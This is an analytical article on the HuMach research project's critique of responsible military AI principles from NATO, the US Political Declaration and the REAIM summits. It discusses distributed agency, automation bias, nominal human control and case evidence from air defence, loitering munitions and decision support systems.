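# The HuMach project's critique of responsible AI principles for the military

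## The project and the principles it examines

HuMach is a research project at the University of Southern Denmark on how people and artificial intelligence (AI) systems make military decisions together. Its full title is "Human-Machine Interaction: The Distributed Agency of Humans and Machines in Military AI". Its leader is Ingvild Bode, a professor of international politics and director of the university's Center for War Studies.

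Much of the project's material is a group of legally non-binding documents, adopted since 2021, in which governments say they will develop and use military AI responsibly. Researchers refer to these documents collectively as the responsible AI framework. The principles call for human responsibility and oversight, and HuMach's researchers ask whether they also give any guidance on human-machine interaction, meaning how people and AI systems exchange information and influence each other while carrying out a task. For example, an officer who signs off on a computer's recommendation is formally overseeing it, but Bode's team thinks the principles leave open whether she had the time and information to disagree.

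### HuMach and its sister projects

The Independent Research Fund Denmark funds the project with a Sapere Aude starting grant of DKK 5.8 million. Jørgensen (2023) reported for the university in *Sapere Aude grant for Ingvild Bode* that Bode was one of 39 researchers to win such a grant in 2023. According to the Center for War Studies in *HuMach. Human-Machine Interaction* (2024), the project runs from 1 August 2024 to 31 July 2028 and has four outside collaborators: Denise Garcia of Northeastern University, Katherine Chandler of Georgetown University, Anisa Heritage of the Royal Military Academy Sandhurst and Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Chandler and Heritage take part in a personal capacity. The team held its first meeting in Boston in October 2024, according to the project's social media account (HuMach, 2025).

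The team plans to start with theory, by developing the concept of distributed agency, Bode's term for decision-making that arises from people and machines together and that nobody can credit to either alone. It then wants to find out how distributed agency affects soldiers' "deliberative space", which Bode explained to Jørgensen as the extent to which they can critically assess or question an AI system's output. Finally, it plans to work out what governance would have to provide. Bode said her biggest concern was that states may be building AI into weapons and other military applications without fully appreciating the consequences.

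Bode and Nadibaidze published the project's starting argument before HuMach began, in an April 2024 essay for the *Symposium on Military AI and the Law of Armed Conflict* on the international law blog Opinio Juris. The essay ends with a note that it outlines the initial thinking behind HuMach. In it, they argued that working with AI may change the quality of human agency in war, meaning people's ability to make choices and act. They also considered how far the responsible AI framework deals with that change, and they welcomed its breadth but found its guidance imprecise. Anna Nadibaidze is now a postdoctoral researcher on HuMach, where, according to Lund University's *Conceptualizing the Human Role in Warfare* (2025), she studies how far the framework addresses the change in human agency.

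Bode has led two other projects that share people and ideas with HuMach. AutoNorms, which the European Research Council funded from August 2020 to July 2025, studied how the everyday practices of militaries in China, Japan, Russia and the United States create norms around autonomous weapons. Its follow-up, AutoPractices, is also funded by the council. *How AI is reshaping the rules of war* (Ruigrok, 2026) describes its product as a toolkit of practical guidance on strengthening human control throughout a system's lifecycle, from the decision to develop it to its retirement.

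### Why the framework covers more than autonomous weapons

Governments came to the principles through an older debate about autonomous weapon systems, which select and engage targets without human intervention. Diplomats have discussed these weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that 128 countries have ratified. They decide by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement. SIPRI's 2026 yearbook notes that states historically approached military AI through these weapons, and that policymakers have given the wider subject more attention since 2023.

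A debate about autonomous weapons leaves out the AI decision support systems that militaries also use. This software analyses data, makes predictions or recommends actions to people who take the final decision. Because a person still decides, it falls outside the definition of an autonomous weapon even when it shapes a decision to use force. US forces used a chatbot from the AI company Anthropic to identify nearly 1,000 strike targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, according to a Washington Post report that NV summarised in *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). A rule about weapons that attack without human intervention would not cover this use if a person approved each strike.

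Bode and Nadibaidze welcomed this breadth. The framework assumes that AI will enter many military processes and that people will work alongside it in most of them. It also covers the lifecycle of systems, which matters because engineers and buyers decide much of what an operator can see and question long before anyone uses the system in the field.

The Geneva talks have continued in parallel, with modest results. In September 2026, NV reports, US and Russian diplomats removed several safeguards from the draft text. One would have required people to verify targets identified by AI before a strike, a rule aimed at decision support. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that in November the conference gave itself until 2028 to "elaborate" a possible accord, without committing to binding rules on autonomous weapons. International humanitarian law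 still applies to any military use of AI, but states' promises under the responsible AI framework remain voluntary.

### NATO's principles of responsible use

The oldest of the texts is NATO's first AI strategy, which the alliance's defence ministers agreed on 21 October 2021 (NATO, 2021). It contains six principles of responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Only the governability principle mentions human-machine interaction.

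All NATO members have endorsed the principles, which therefore have firmer support than the later texts. The principles have little legal force. NATO describes them as a baseline for members, some of which already had their own principles, and specifies that they do not affect or replace existing obligations.

NATO revised the strategy in July 2024 and kept all six principles. Most of the new material is about putting them into practice, through standards, assessment templates, review processes and a network of test centres. The tone is also more impatient, as NATO now considers it "vital" to use technologies such as generative AI "as soon as possible" where applicable.

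### The US Political Declaration

In February 2023 the United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Its ten measures cover areas such as compliance with international law, training, rigorous testing and review of high-consequence uses by senior officials. The measures are worded as things states "should" do, and Bode and Nadibaidze class the declaration as soft law. However, the Lieber Institute's commentary *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* interprets the declaration's first paragraph as requiring endorsing states to ensure that their armed forces adopt and implement the principles.

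Support grew quickly at first. By November 2023, when the State Department announced the start of implementation, 45 other governments had joined, according to Fox Business' *US initiative for 'responsible' military use of AI picks up support*. The total was 54 states in March 2024, when the State Department hosted the first plenary meeting, described in Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The participants planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States. Breaking Defense reported in *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal to co-lead global push* (2024) that much of the agenda came from the Pentagon's own practice, including the AI ethics principles it had adopted during Donald Trump's first term, and that the group intended to meet again in 2025.

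The process then stopped. *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, an early 2026 analysis in Just Security, dates the halt to the change of US administration in 2025. The text and its endorsements still exist, but the United States, which convened the signatories, has lost interest in convening them again. In October 2025 it voted against a UN resolution on military AI that it had previously supported, arguing that the resolution risked leading to "centralized control over a critical technology". In January 2026 the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, released an AI strategy that mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle and limits the use of AI to "any lawful use".

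### The REAIM summits

The remaining three texts come from the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM, which the Netherlands and South Korea started. Companies, academics and civil society groups attend alongside governments, but people count only the endorsements of states. None of the three texts is binding.

The first summit, held in The Hague in February 2023, produced a Call to Action. Bode and Nadibaidze count more than 55 states that supported it, including the United States and China. The second, held in Seoul in September 2024, produced a Blueprint for Action with 20 actions, which over 60 countries supported. The United States endorsed the Blueprint but China did not, mainly because of a passage on keeping humans involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Just Security. After Seoul, the two founding governments also took the subject to the UN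 General Assembly, partly to reach states that the summits had left out.

The third summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Its outcome, the Pathways to Action, is meant to turn the earlier principles into practice, and REAIM (2026) refers in it to decision support systems by name. Three figures for its support are in circulation, and each is right for its date, because states could add their names after the summit closed:

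- 35 of the 85 attending states signed on the last day, as Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, reported for Reuters.
- 40 had endorsed it by 26 February, according to RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a Singapore research school.
- 45 were on the list kept by Spain's Foreign Ministry, in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), as it stood in July.

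Even the last figure is well below Seoul's. Neither the United States nor China is on the list, a first for a REAIM outcome. India and Israel are also missing, as is Russia, which did not attend the summit. Poland and the three Baltic states are missing too, although as NATO members they had already signed up to the alliance's six principles.

Explanations differ for why support fell. Delegates told Waldersee that uncertainty about relations between Washington and its European allies had made some governments wary of signing anything jointly. RSIS adds that the summit took place months later than planned and lost momentum. Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, said some states were uncomfortable endorsing policies more concrete than those of earlier years. Her explanation matters for HuMach's critique because Bode and her colleagues want the framework to be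 more precise, which may reduce the number of signatories. The evidence doesn't settle whether she is right, because the text became more concrete in the same period in which the United States turned against the whole enterprise, and a list of signatories doesn't show which of the two kept a given country away.

HuMach's researchers also took part in the process they criticise. Before the A Coruña summit, a Global Commission with a two-year mandate from the Dutch government wrote a report on how to turn the summit declarations into guidance. Garcia was one of its commissioners and Bode one of its experts. RSIS finds that the Pathways to Action broadly reflects the commission's three guiding principles, one of which is support for "informed human agency". States took up two of the commission's five core recommendations. They left out a binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear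 weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts.

Outside these forums, the leaders of the two largest military powers, Trump and Xi Jinping, agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 that humans must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Neither government has explained how that would work.

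## How working with AI changes human decisions

Governments that promise to keep humans involved in military decisions often mean that a person will approve what a machine proposes. HuMach's theory starts from the suspicion that this approval may change very little. Bode (2025) gives the fullest account of the theory so far in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a policy brief written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, five months after the project began.

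### The person in the loop

The debate on autonomous weapons sorted systems by where a person stands in the decision-making loop, the sequence that runs from finding a target to attacking it:

- In the loop, a person must authorise the use of force, either by considering a specific target or by choosing from a list.
- On the loop, the system can detect targets and fire on them by itself, while a person supervises and may have a short time to veto.
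- Off the loop, the system finds, tracks and attacks targets without any human involvement, which makes it an autonomous weapon system.

Regulators inside and outside the military often respond to automated decisions by requiring a human in or on the loop. Bode objects that this requirement covers where the person is in the process but not what that person can do there. An officer counts as in the loop whether she has ten seconds and a set of coordinates or an hour, the raw footage and a colleague to consult. Bode cites the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who found that such rules typically ignore people's needs, skills and frailties, and how a machine shapes the behaviour of the people who work with it. At a UN meeting in Geneva in June, Bode (2026) called the result "nominal human control", in which people appear to perform legal, safety and ethical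 functions but lack the time, information or mental capacity to do so.

The loop model also draws attention to the last step. By then, engineers and buyers have already settled much of what the operator sees, so Bode prefers to look at the whole lifecycle. In her section of *Myth, Power, and Agency*, a joint article by Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues (2025), she accepts that autonomy and human control can go together. Someone who limits where, when and against what a weapon may operate can have considerable control without approving individual strikes.

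### From control to agency

Bode wants the debate to cover human agency as well as human control, because "control" suggests that influence runs only from the person to the machine, which makes it hard to ask how the machine affects the person. Older technology mostly took over physical tasks, such as moving or aiming a weapon. AI systems also take over part of the thinking when they sort information, recognise objects or recommend a course of action, and the person then reasons with the systems' output.

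The definition of human agency has changed several times across Bode's projects:

- In the CIGI brief of January 2025, Bode defined it as the capacity to decide and act.
- Later that year her AutoNorms team gave the UN Secretary-General a three-part version in AutoNorms' *Submission pursuant to A/RES/79/239*. People must be able to understand a system's functions and effects in context, decide on suitable actions in time, and act so that "responsibility is guaranteed".
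- The toolkit of January 2026, the AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), added that people must be able to "reasonably foresee" the effects. It also replaced the guarantee of responsibility with the ability to act in a way that can affect how the system is used.
- In June 2026 Bode told the Geneva meeting that she understood human agency as the "intentional capacity to take actions and affect outcomes".

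The three-part version is the most useful of these because an outsider could check it. An investigator could ask whether an operator knew the system's weaknesses, how many seconds she had, and whether she could have stopped the attack.

The toolkit drops responsibility from the definition of agency, which matters because evidence can now bear on how the two are connected. Under the earlier definition, anyone who lost responsibility had automatically lost agency. The AutoPractices team lists legal accountability among six reasons to protect agency, alongside moral judgement, mitigation of bias, strategic benefit, the unreliability of current AI and the danger that human skills will deteriorate.

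The toolkit's definition of agency also covers groups of people across the lifecycle, following an approach that *Ensuring the exercise of human agency in AI-based military systems* (Bode, Nadibaidze and colleagues, 2025) had set out for AutoNorms. Some of the toolkit's 49 contributing experts remarked that the wording still seemed to be about the moment of use. By June 2026 Bode was presenting agency as an "under-recognized dimension" of human judgement and control, which makes it more a condition for them than an alternative to them. This fits the draft text in the Geneva talks, which already refers to judgement and control.

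### Why strengths do not simply add up

Armed forces tend to describe human-machine interaction as teamwork that combines the strengths of both. Bode quotes a US Army official who wants formations "more capable than the sum" of their human or robotic elements, and a 2018 British concept note that divides tasks according to what humans and machines each do best. In this view, machines are tools and people receive the benefits. Bode relies on American and British documents here and says it is unclear whether other militaries think the same way.

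She traces the idea to lists that engineers have used since at least the 1970s, known as MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". If machines search data faster and people judge context better, the engineer assigns the searching to machines and the judging to people. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with technology, have long objected to this method. Sidney Dekker and David Woods pointed out that it assumes fixed strengths and weaknesses. Giving one task to a machine changes the tasks that remain. An operator who used to track aircraft now watches a machine track them, and people are poor at staying alert for rare mistakes.

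The objection refutes the claim that human and machine strengths add up automatically, but it doesn't show that people perform worse overall with AI. A machine may remove a large weakness and create a smaller one. The balance will differ from task to task, and Bode's brief contains no measurements of it.

### Agency as a spectrum

Bode's alternative, distributed agency, draws on actor-network theory, an approach in the social study of science that counts "whoever or whatever takes part in the process" as an actor of a kind. On this view, agency arises in the relations between people and technology, so a researcher can't find it by examining either alone.

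Suppose a decision support system ranks 200 buildings as possible targets, an analyst examines the top 20 and a commander approves five. People make every formal decision, but the ranking determines which buildings anyone examines, and the people who built the system chose how it ranks them.

Bode places such arrangements on a spectrum from more room for human decision-making to more room for machine decision-making. Much depends on whether the software describes a situation, predicts what will happen or prescribes a course of action. The AutoNorms team thinks prescriptive systems make over-trust worse because they narrow the options a person considers. Bode adds that giving the machine more room to decide may matter less in data processing than in nominating targets, and she suggests that militaries map their own practices on the spectrum.

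The spectrum is still only a rough illustration. Bode's diagram shows five unnamed practices, and she gives no rule for placing a real one. The design is also in some tension with her argument. She rejects the idea of a machine agency separate from people, since people design the systems and label their data, but she puts "machine agency" at one end of the line. "Agency" here involves intention and reasoning when applied to people, but only making a difference to the outcome when applied to software. The theory is easier to defend if "machine agency" means only the system's share of influence.

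### How people lose agency

Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement or other evidence, is among the best-documented psychological biases that can reduce people's agency. Citing research by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, Bode says that stress and pressure increase it. The AutoNorms team warns that people may over-trust a system even when they know it can malfunction. The operational danger is that people stop checking the output and miss errors, such as when software trained on data from one setting misreads another.

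Even an operator who is alert to this bias may not have time to correct for it. Militaries want to fight at machine speed, so the delay a person adds starts to look like a fault. Crews of some air defence systems have only seconds to authorise fire, which Bode considers too little time to assess a target critically. Adding sensors also produces more data than people can read, which gives commanders a reason to add more AI.

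Opaque systems make it harder for operators to use whatever time they have. Operators who can't follow how a complex system classifies an object are more likely to misunderstand the system's behaviour. The output may also lack the context needed to interpret what people on the ground are doing.

Passive supervision gradually reduces the operator's readiness. When the machine does the routine work, she is underloaded until she suddenly has to act very fast, and then she is overloaded. By that point she may have lost track of the situation. Human-factors researchers also describe "skills fade", the loss of abilities that people no longer practise.

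These effects multiply when systems are linked. One soldier may control several connected platforms that also draw on the output of other systems. The AutoNorms team argues that people in such a network can act on individual outputs without exercising much agency over the whole. An error made early in the chain may look like an established fact by the time it reaches the final decision-maker.

### Moral and legal consequences

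Bode argues that shifting decisions towards machines reduces moral agency, meaning the capacity to judge right and wrong and remain responsible for one's choices. Following Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz, she attributes this to AI making killing systematic and routine and reducing people to data. The AutoNorms team adds that soldiers may feel less morally responsible for decisions about other people's lives. Outsiders may still blame the human supervisor for everything. Bode uses Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for a process they barely influenced, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

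*Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), a chapter from the US defence department research centre DKI APCSS, takes a calmer view. It argues that long-range artillery, strategic bombing and precision weapons had already put distance between those who use force and those who suffer it, and that AI speeds up this trend but does not fundamentally alter the moral structure of war. Bode's own history of air defence since the 1960s lends some support to the idea of continuity. But distance is only part of her concern, because decision support software, unlike a longer-range gun, can influence which target a soldier chooses.

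Working with AI raises legal concerns both before and after an attack. International humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and take precautions. Time pressure, opacity and automation bias make these judgements harder. After an unlawful attack, a court needs a person to hold accountable, but with linked systems there may be no one who knew or controlled enough to be held responsible. Legal scholars call this a responsibility gap. Bode says that distributed agency "raises questions" about compliance, but does not claim that it makes an attack illegal.

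### Evidence from systems already in use

Most of the evidence comes from AutoNorms and predates HuMach. Bode (2025) wrote *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* as a note for the Global Commission, which the Dutch government launched at the 2023 REAIM summit. She used open sources to compare air defence systems, loitering munitions and AI decision support systems. She concluded that people remain involved in all three but that the quality of their control has declined, and that military practice is setting a norm under which this decline is acceptable.

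#### Air defence

At least 89 states operate air defence systems. Engineers began automating them in the 1960s because crews could not react quickly enough to low-flying anti-ship missiles. The French Crotale, for example, automates every decision in detecting and tracking a target, and the operator has limited time to override it.

This part of the note draws on *Meaning-less Human Control*, in which Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued automated and autonomous features in 28 systems. They also examined five incidents where air defence systems hit the wrong aircraft. Three involved airliners: Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 in 2014 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 in 2020. The other two were friendly-fire cases during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Bode and Watts concluded that automation had turned operators from active controllers into passive supervisors,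 whose role was both minimal and "impossibly complex".

The two researchers set three conditions for meaningful human control, the demand that people keep real, not just formal, control over the use of force. Operators must understand how the system selects targets, including its known weaknesses, understand the situation, and have the capacity to scrutinise the machine's decision. In 2021 the researchers focused mainly on the moment of use. The AutoPractices team later emphasised earlier stages, quoting a collaborator who warned that at the use stage "it might be too late". The two views are compatible, because designers and commanders decide in advance whether operators will have what they need to meet these conditions.

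The five incidents show that human-machine interaction can contribute to disaster, but not how often it does. Bode and Watts chose them because the systems had failed and because more information than usual was available about the operators. To calculate a failure rate, a researcher would also need to know how many engagements went well, including those in which an operator caught a mistake. To blame automation in particular, the researcher would need to compare these crews with crews of less automated systems under similar pressure, who might also misidentify aircraft and might fail to stop the missiles the automation was built to stop. The catalogue of 28 systems helps somewhat because the researchers did not limit it to failures. It shows that such automation is widespread, but it does not show that the automation usually leaves operators helpless.

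#### Loitering munitions

A loitering munition is an expendable uncrewed aircraft that can hover over an area, detect a target and explode into it. At least 15 militaries have them. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, a follow-up study by Bode and Watts, examined anti-personnel models that can stay in the air for 15 minutes to six hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 km. Whoever launches one may not know exactly what it will strike, or where, because the longest range covers nearly 8,000 square kilometres and a street that was empty at launch may be full of people hours later.

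Most manufacturers say that a person remains in or on the loop, but many also hint that their products could attack without one. The Turkish Kargu-2 shows how hard these claims are to verify. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used it autonomously in March 2020. The manufacturer, STM, replied that the Kargu-2's missions are carried out entirely by an operator, although it had earlier advertised "both autonomous and manual modes".

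This is good evidence of what the weapons can do but weaker evidence of how soldiers use them. Bode suggests that if parties to a conflict have a latent capability to attack without approval, they may eventually use it. In the CIGI brief, she cites reports that Ukrainian loitering munitions already release force without human approval in the final stage of an attack. Even so, the endurance and range figures show only that a decision could go out of date before the strike. They don't measure how often that happens, or how often an operator who is still connected calls off a strike, which would be impossible with a shell once fired.

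#### Decision support systems

Bode relies on a few publicly reported cases of decision support systems, chiefly the US military's Project Maven and software used in the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. She argues that these systems risk turning people into cogs in a larger process. The systems are used at many stages of targeting, speed up decisions, and encourage both automation bias and action bias, the preference for doing something over doing nothing.

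Bode says the reported cases are varied enough to count as representative, but varied cases can still be atypical, and journalists have good reason to report the most troubling ones. Open sources also seldom reveal how an analyst weighed a recommendation or how many she rejected. Of the three types, decision support is the closest to HuMach's central question but has the least public evidence.

### Whether the concept adds anything

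A sceptic could accept all the risks and still see no need for the idea of distributed agency, because automation bias and poor design would already explain most of the air defence failures. Johnson, in *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?*, also warns that decision support systems may undermine moral agency through automation bias, over-reliance and the tendency to see machines as human.

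Bode gives two reasons for using the concept in the article with Csernatoni and colleagues. It draws attention to well-known human-factors problems that the debate on military AI has neglected, and it pushes governments to specify whether the person in the loop is there to correct errors, protect human dignity or ensure accountability. The concept is useful in both ways, but neither provides a new explanation.

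The concept of distributed agency adds something when nobody makes an obvious mistake. Suppose a system's recommendations are accurate and an officer checks each one carefully. She shows no automation bias, but the software has still selected which options she sees. Distributed agency describes this influence, which a search for human error would miss.

Bode makes a stronger claim when she criticises what she calls a problem-solving approach, in which militaries and developers expect better technology, such as systems that are easier to interpret, to remove the difficulties. A good interface, thorough training and enough time should restore human agency if poor design caused the loss, but not fully if the loss comes from sharing the thinking itself with AI. Researchers could test this by giving similar teams the same decisions with and without a well-designed system, and comparing which options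 they considered and what they chose. Bode's case studies do not include such a comparison. The theory is also unfinished. *Who acts?*, a 2026 conference paper, still described agency as "under-theorised" in debates on military AI.

Responsibility is a harder problem because, when no one can credit a decision to the person or the machine alone, a commander may use the software's part in it as an excuse. Bode accepts that acknowledging the AI's influence reinforces existing worries about responsibility gaps. But she argues that distributed agency does not mean giving up the requirement for human agency over the use of force, and that people must remain the decision-makers and be genuinely able to do the job.

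This reply rightly separates the factual question of who influenced a decision from the legal and moral question of who must answer for it. A machine can influence a decision without being a possible defendant. But the reply doesn't say which human should answer. Holding the operator solely responsible would recreate the moral crumple zone whenever she lacked the time or information to judge. The AutoPractices team's lifecycle approach points instead towards the designers, buyers and commanders who decided how much time and information she would get, though a court would still have to establish what each of them knew and could have changed.

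## What the principles leave undefined

In their 2024 essay, Bode and Nadibaidze found the responsible AI framework too imprecise to supply a standard for judging whether a commander gave an operator enough time.

The HuMach researchers did approve of the breadth of the responsible AI approach, which covers decision support and the whole lifecycle, and of the REAIM format, which includes participants other than governments. The texts support the point about breadth. NATO applies its principles to every type of AI application throughout its lifecycle. The Blueprint for Action (REAIM, 2024) lists decision support for combat among the uses that deserve particular attention, alongside AI-enabled weapons and cyber operations. However, the AutoNorms team told the UN in 2025 that only a limited number of participants were raising decision support, even at the REAIM summits.

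### A word everyone can accept

Bode and Nadibaidze call responsible AI a "floating signifier", a term people can interpret in different ways, often to suit their own interests. They write that most participants at the 2023 summit in The Hague agreed on the importance of being responsible but not on how to achieve it. They also quote Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy secretary of defence, who promised that Replicator, a plan to produce large numbers of expendable autonomous systems, would follow the Pentagon's "responsible and ethical approach". A campaigner against autonomous weapons could also describe opposing Replicator as responsible and ethical.

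The word still has some content. Governments that endorsed the REAIM Blueprint accepted that responsibility and accountability "can never be transferred to machines", so a ministry that blamed an unlawful strike on its software would be breaking its promise. The US *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023), as archived by AGORA, also commits signatories to "explicit, well-defined uses" and rigorous testing. A military that used logistics software to select targets without testing it for that purpose would clearly fall short. The criticism is much stronger on how people and software should work together.

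A defender of the framework could argue that vague wording was needed to get rivals to sign anything. The United States and China both signed the 2023 Call to Action, which a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*, described as "modest". A year later, China did not endorse the Seoul text, which had a specific passage on human control over nuclear weapons. This is consistent with the argument but doesn't prove that the passage was the reason. If each government can supply its own meaning, however, its signature is weak evidence of what its officers will do. Vague wording may keep rivals talking, which has some value, without restraining any of them.

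### What counts as appropriate

Bode and Nadibaidze find that, beyond broad commitments to law, accountability, oversight and training, it is unclear what "appropriate" human-machine interaction is and what kinds of human agency it involves. Their essay discusses the US Declaration and the first REAIM summit but does not analyse NATO's principles. The objection still fits NATO's text best, because it is the only one of the five texts that contains the phrase "appropriate human-machine interaction".

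The governability principle requires NATO members to be able to detect unintended consequences and switch off a misbehaving system. They must also build and use AI applications that allow for "appropriate human-machine interaction", a phrase NATO doesn't define. Similarly, the responsibility principle calls for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and AI applications must be "appropriately understandable". NATO explains that its principle on bias concerns bias against people's traits, such as gender or ethnicity, so it doesn't cover the bias of over-trusting a machine.

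The US Declaration is more specific about users. In AGORA's copy, signatories agree to train the people who use AI or approve its use, so that they can make "appropriate context-informed judgments" and reduce the risk of automation bias. None of the other four texts mentions automation bias by name. Training the approvers is useful because they may never operate the system themselves, but training doesn't reliably stop people from over-trusting a system. The Declaration's sentence on oversight concerns senior officials who supervise the development and deployment of high-consequence systems, and has little to do with the officer who must decide about a particular target.

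Governments at the first summit came closer to HuMach's concern than the project acknowledges. In the Call to Action (REAIM, 2023), they asked for human oversight "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities", and for research, education and training on how users interact with and rely on AI systems. Bode quoted the sentence on oversight in her May 2025 note for the Global Commission, but stopped just before the words about time and capacities. Those words describe almost exactly the problem she calls nominal human control, although they don't specify how much time is enough.

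The REAIM Blueprint, agreed in Seoul, dropped the clause on time. It calls instead for "appropriate human involvement", including measures on human judgement and control over the use of force. It adds that personnel should be able to "adequately understand, explain, trace and trust" what a system produces. "Adequately" may be meant to rule out excessive trust, but nobody stated this. The Blueprint improved on its predecessor's treatment of decision support but was weaker on the limits of the people involved.

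REAIM returned to human limits in A Coruña. Its Pathways to Action states that decision support systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". It then lists what governments should consider when deciding how far to involve people: the operational context, the system's function and technical characteristics, the risks and benefits, and human factors "such as training and fatigue". This comes closer to an account of appropriate interaction than any of the earlier texts. However, the list does not weight these factors or set a minimum, and it does not mention time, although the words "among other factors" leave room for it.

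Scholars outside HuMach have reached similar conclusions. In *Principles of Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence and Applicable International Law*, Liivoja (2025) compared national and international sets of principles with existing law. He credits many of the sets with making clear that human involvement is about more than the person who pulls the trigger, but finds that phrases such as "appropriate human involvement" seem to raise "as many questions as they answer". In *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, Davidovic (2025) argues that policymakers need a careful classification of the ways people can control AI. According to PRIO, the Oslo peace research institute where she works, she thinks policymakers must also be explicit about why they want people involved.

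### An invented example: 240 targets in eight hours

Suppose a decision support system sends one reviewer 240 target nominations during an eight-hour shift, which gives her two minutes for each. If a proper check against other intelligence takes ten minutes, she can check only 48 of them, a fifth of the list. Checking them all in one shift would take five reviewers. If one nomination in 20 is wrong, the list contains 12 mistakes, and checking 48 nominations at random would cover between two and three of them on average.

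Suppose also that her superiors expect her to clear the whole list, so she approves the other 192 largely on the system's word. She is in the loop, and every approval has her name on it, but this is what Bode (2026), in *The Life Cycle of AI in the Military Domain (Part 2)*, calls nominal human control. It is less clear which principles the arrangement would breach:

- **NATO:** Responsibility is clear and the system has an off switch. A critic would have to rely on "appropriate" interaction, judgement and care, and the ministry could answer that two minutes is appropriate.
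- **US Declaration:** The reviewer has had her training and a senior official has approved the workflow. Two minutes may be too short for a judgement informed by context, but the measure requires training and is silent on time. The duty to exercise "appropriate care" is a better basis for complaint, with the usual problem of what the adjective means.
- **Call to Action:** Planners who never considered how much one person can check would have ignored the clause on time and capacities. Planners who considered it and went ahead anyway could say that they had borne it in mind.
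- **Blueprint for Action:** The case depends on whether her involvement is "appropriate" and her understanding of the outputs "adequate".
- **Pathways to Action:** A critic has the best case here, because for 192 nominations the software has in effect replaced her judgement, and by the eighth hour she will be tired. The ministry could still cite the operational context and the benefits of speed.

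Under every text, a critic can make a case and the ministry can answer it, which strongly supports Bode and Nadibaidze's argument. The example also shows why Davidovic wants governments to state their reasons for involving people. Two minutes is enough if the reviewer is there only so that someone is answerable, but the arrangement fails if she is there to catch mistakes.

The ministry might also reply that it exercised control before her shift began. Wood (2026) defends this idea for autonomous weapons, arguing that people can keep meaningful control over a weapon they cannot supervise after launch. One of his examples is an anti-tank weapon that recognises targets by radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farmland and building sites, or use it at night when farmers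 are extremely unlikely to be out. In Wood's view, the commander exercises control by choosing where and when to use the weapon and against what type of target.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks control requires a person to approve every strike, but Bode doesn't think that. It helps the ministry less. Limits on area or type of target could shorten the list of 240 and give the reviewer more time for each nomination. But while a tank has a recognisable signature, a building may look the same whether it houses a headquarters or families. If the limits can't settle in advance how a building is being used, someone still has to examine the evidence. Wood also assumes that commanders act in good faith and understand their system's weaknesses, and the principles would have to ensure that understanding in practice.

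### Whether anyone could write a more exact rule

Some vagueness is unavoidable in a text that covers all military AI. Requiring at least ten minutes for a human decision, for example, would be absurd for a crew defending a ship against a missile. Liivoja suspects that no more detailed statement on human involvement would remain valid for every system. How much involvement the law requires, and when, depends heavily on what the system can do and where a military uses it.

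Herwin Meerveld and Roy Lindelauf, who work on data science for the Dutch defence ministry, take the point further in *Context is Everything* (2025). They combine five domains, such as land and cyberspace, with five types of operation and three levels of conflict, from peace to high-intensity war. They argue that NATO's principles need a different interpretation in each of the 75 resulting contexts. An underwater vehicle that classifies a possible mine works with noisy data and may have to act at once, so its operator needs to see how confident the system is. A satellite operator often has hours or days to decide whether to move a satellite to avoid a collision, and can review the calculation in detail.

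On this view, the details belong in national doctrine, and some governments have supplied them. Liivoja cites a November 2024 British defence directive that requires staff to identify everyone who interacts with an AI system or is affected by it, and to assess the impact on each group. He reads it as covering automation bias and the loss of skills, even when they lead to nothing unlawful. Wood quotes a 2023 US policy that requires autonomous weapons to be "readily understandable to trained operators" and to give clear feedback on their status.

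These examples weaken the claim that responsible AI gives no guidance, but the international texts are still open to that criticism. Meerveld and Lindelauf complain of a "lack of clear, actionable guidance", which they say leads to inconsistent use. Variation between contexts is a reason to avoid one universal number, but governments could still agree that each military must work out how long a proper check takes for a given system and provide enough staff to do it. Under this rule, the time would be ten minutes in one headquarters and something else on a ship.

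Another reply is that officers must already obey international humanitarian law, whatever the principles leave out. Liivoja points to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires armed forces to take constant care to spare civilians and those planning an attack to take all feasible precautions in choosing means and methods. He doubts that personnel can take constant care without understanding how a system might harm civilians. In the invented example, a commander with four spare analysts would struggle to argue that ten-minute checks were not feasible, but one with no spare staff and an attack under way would have a better defence.

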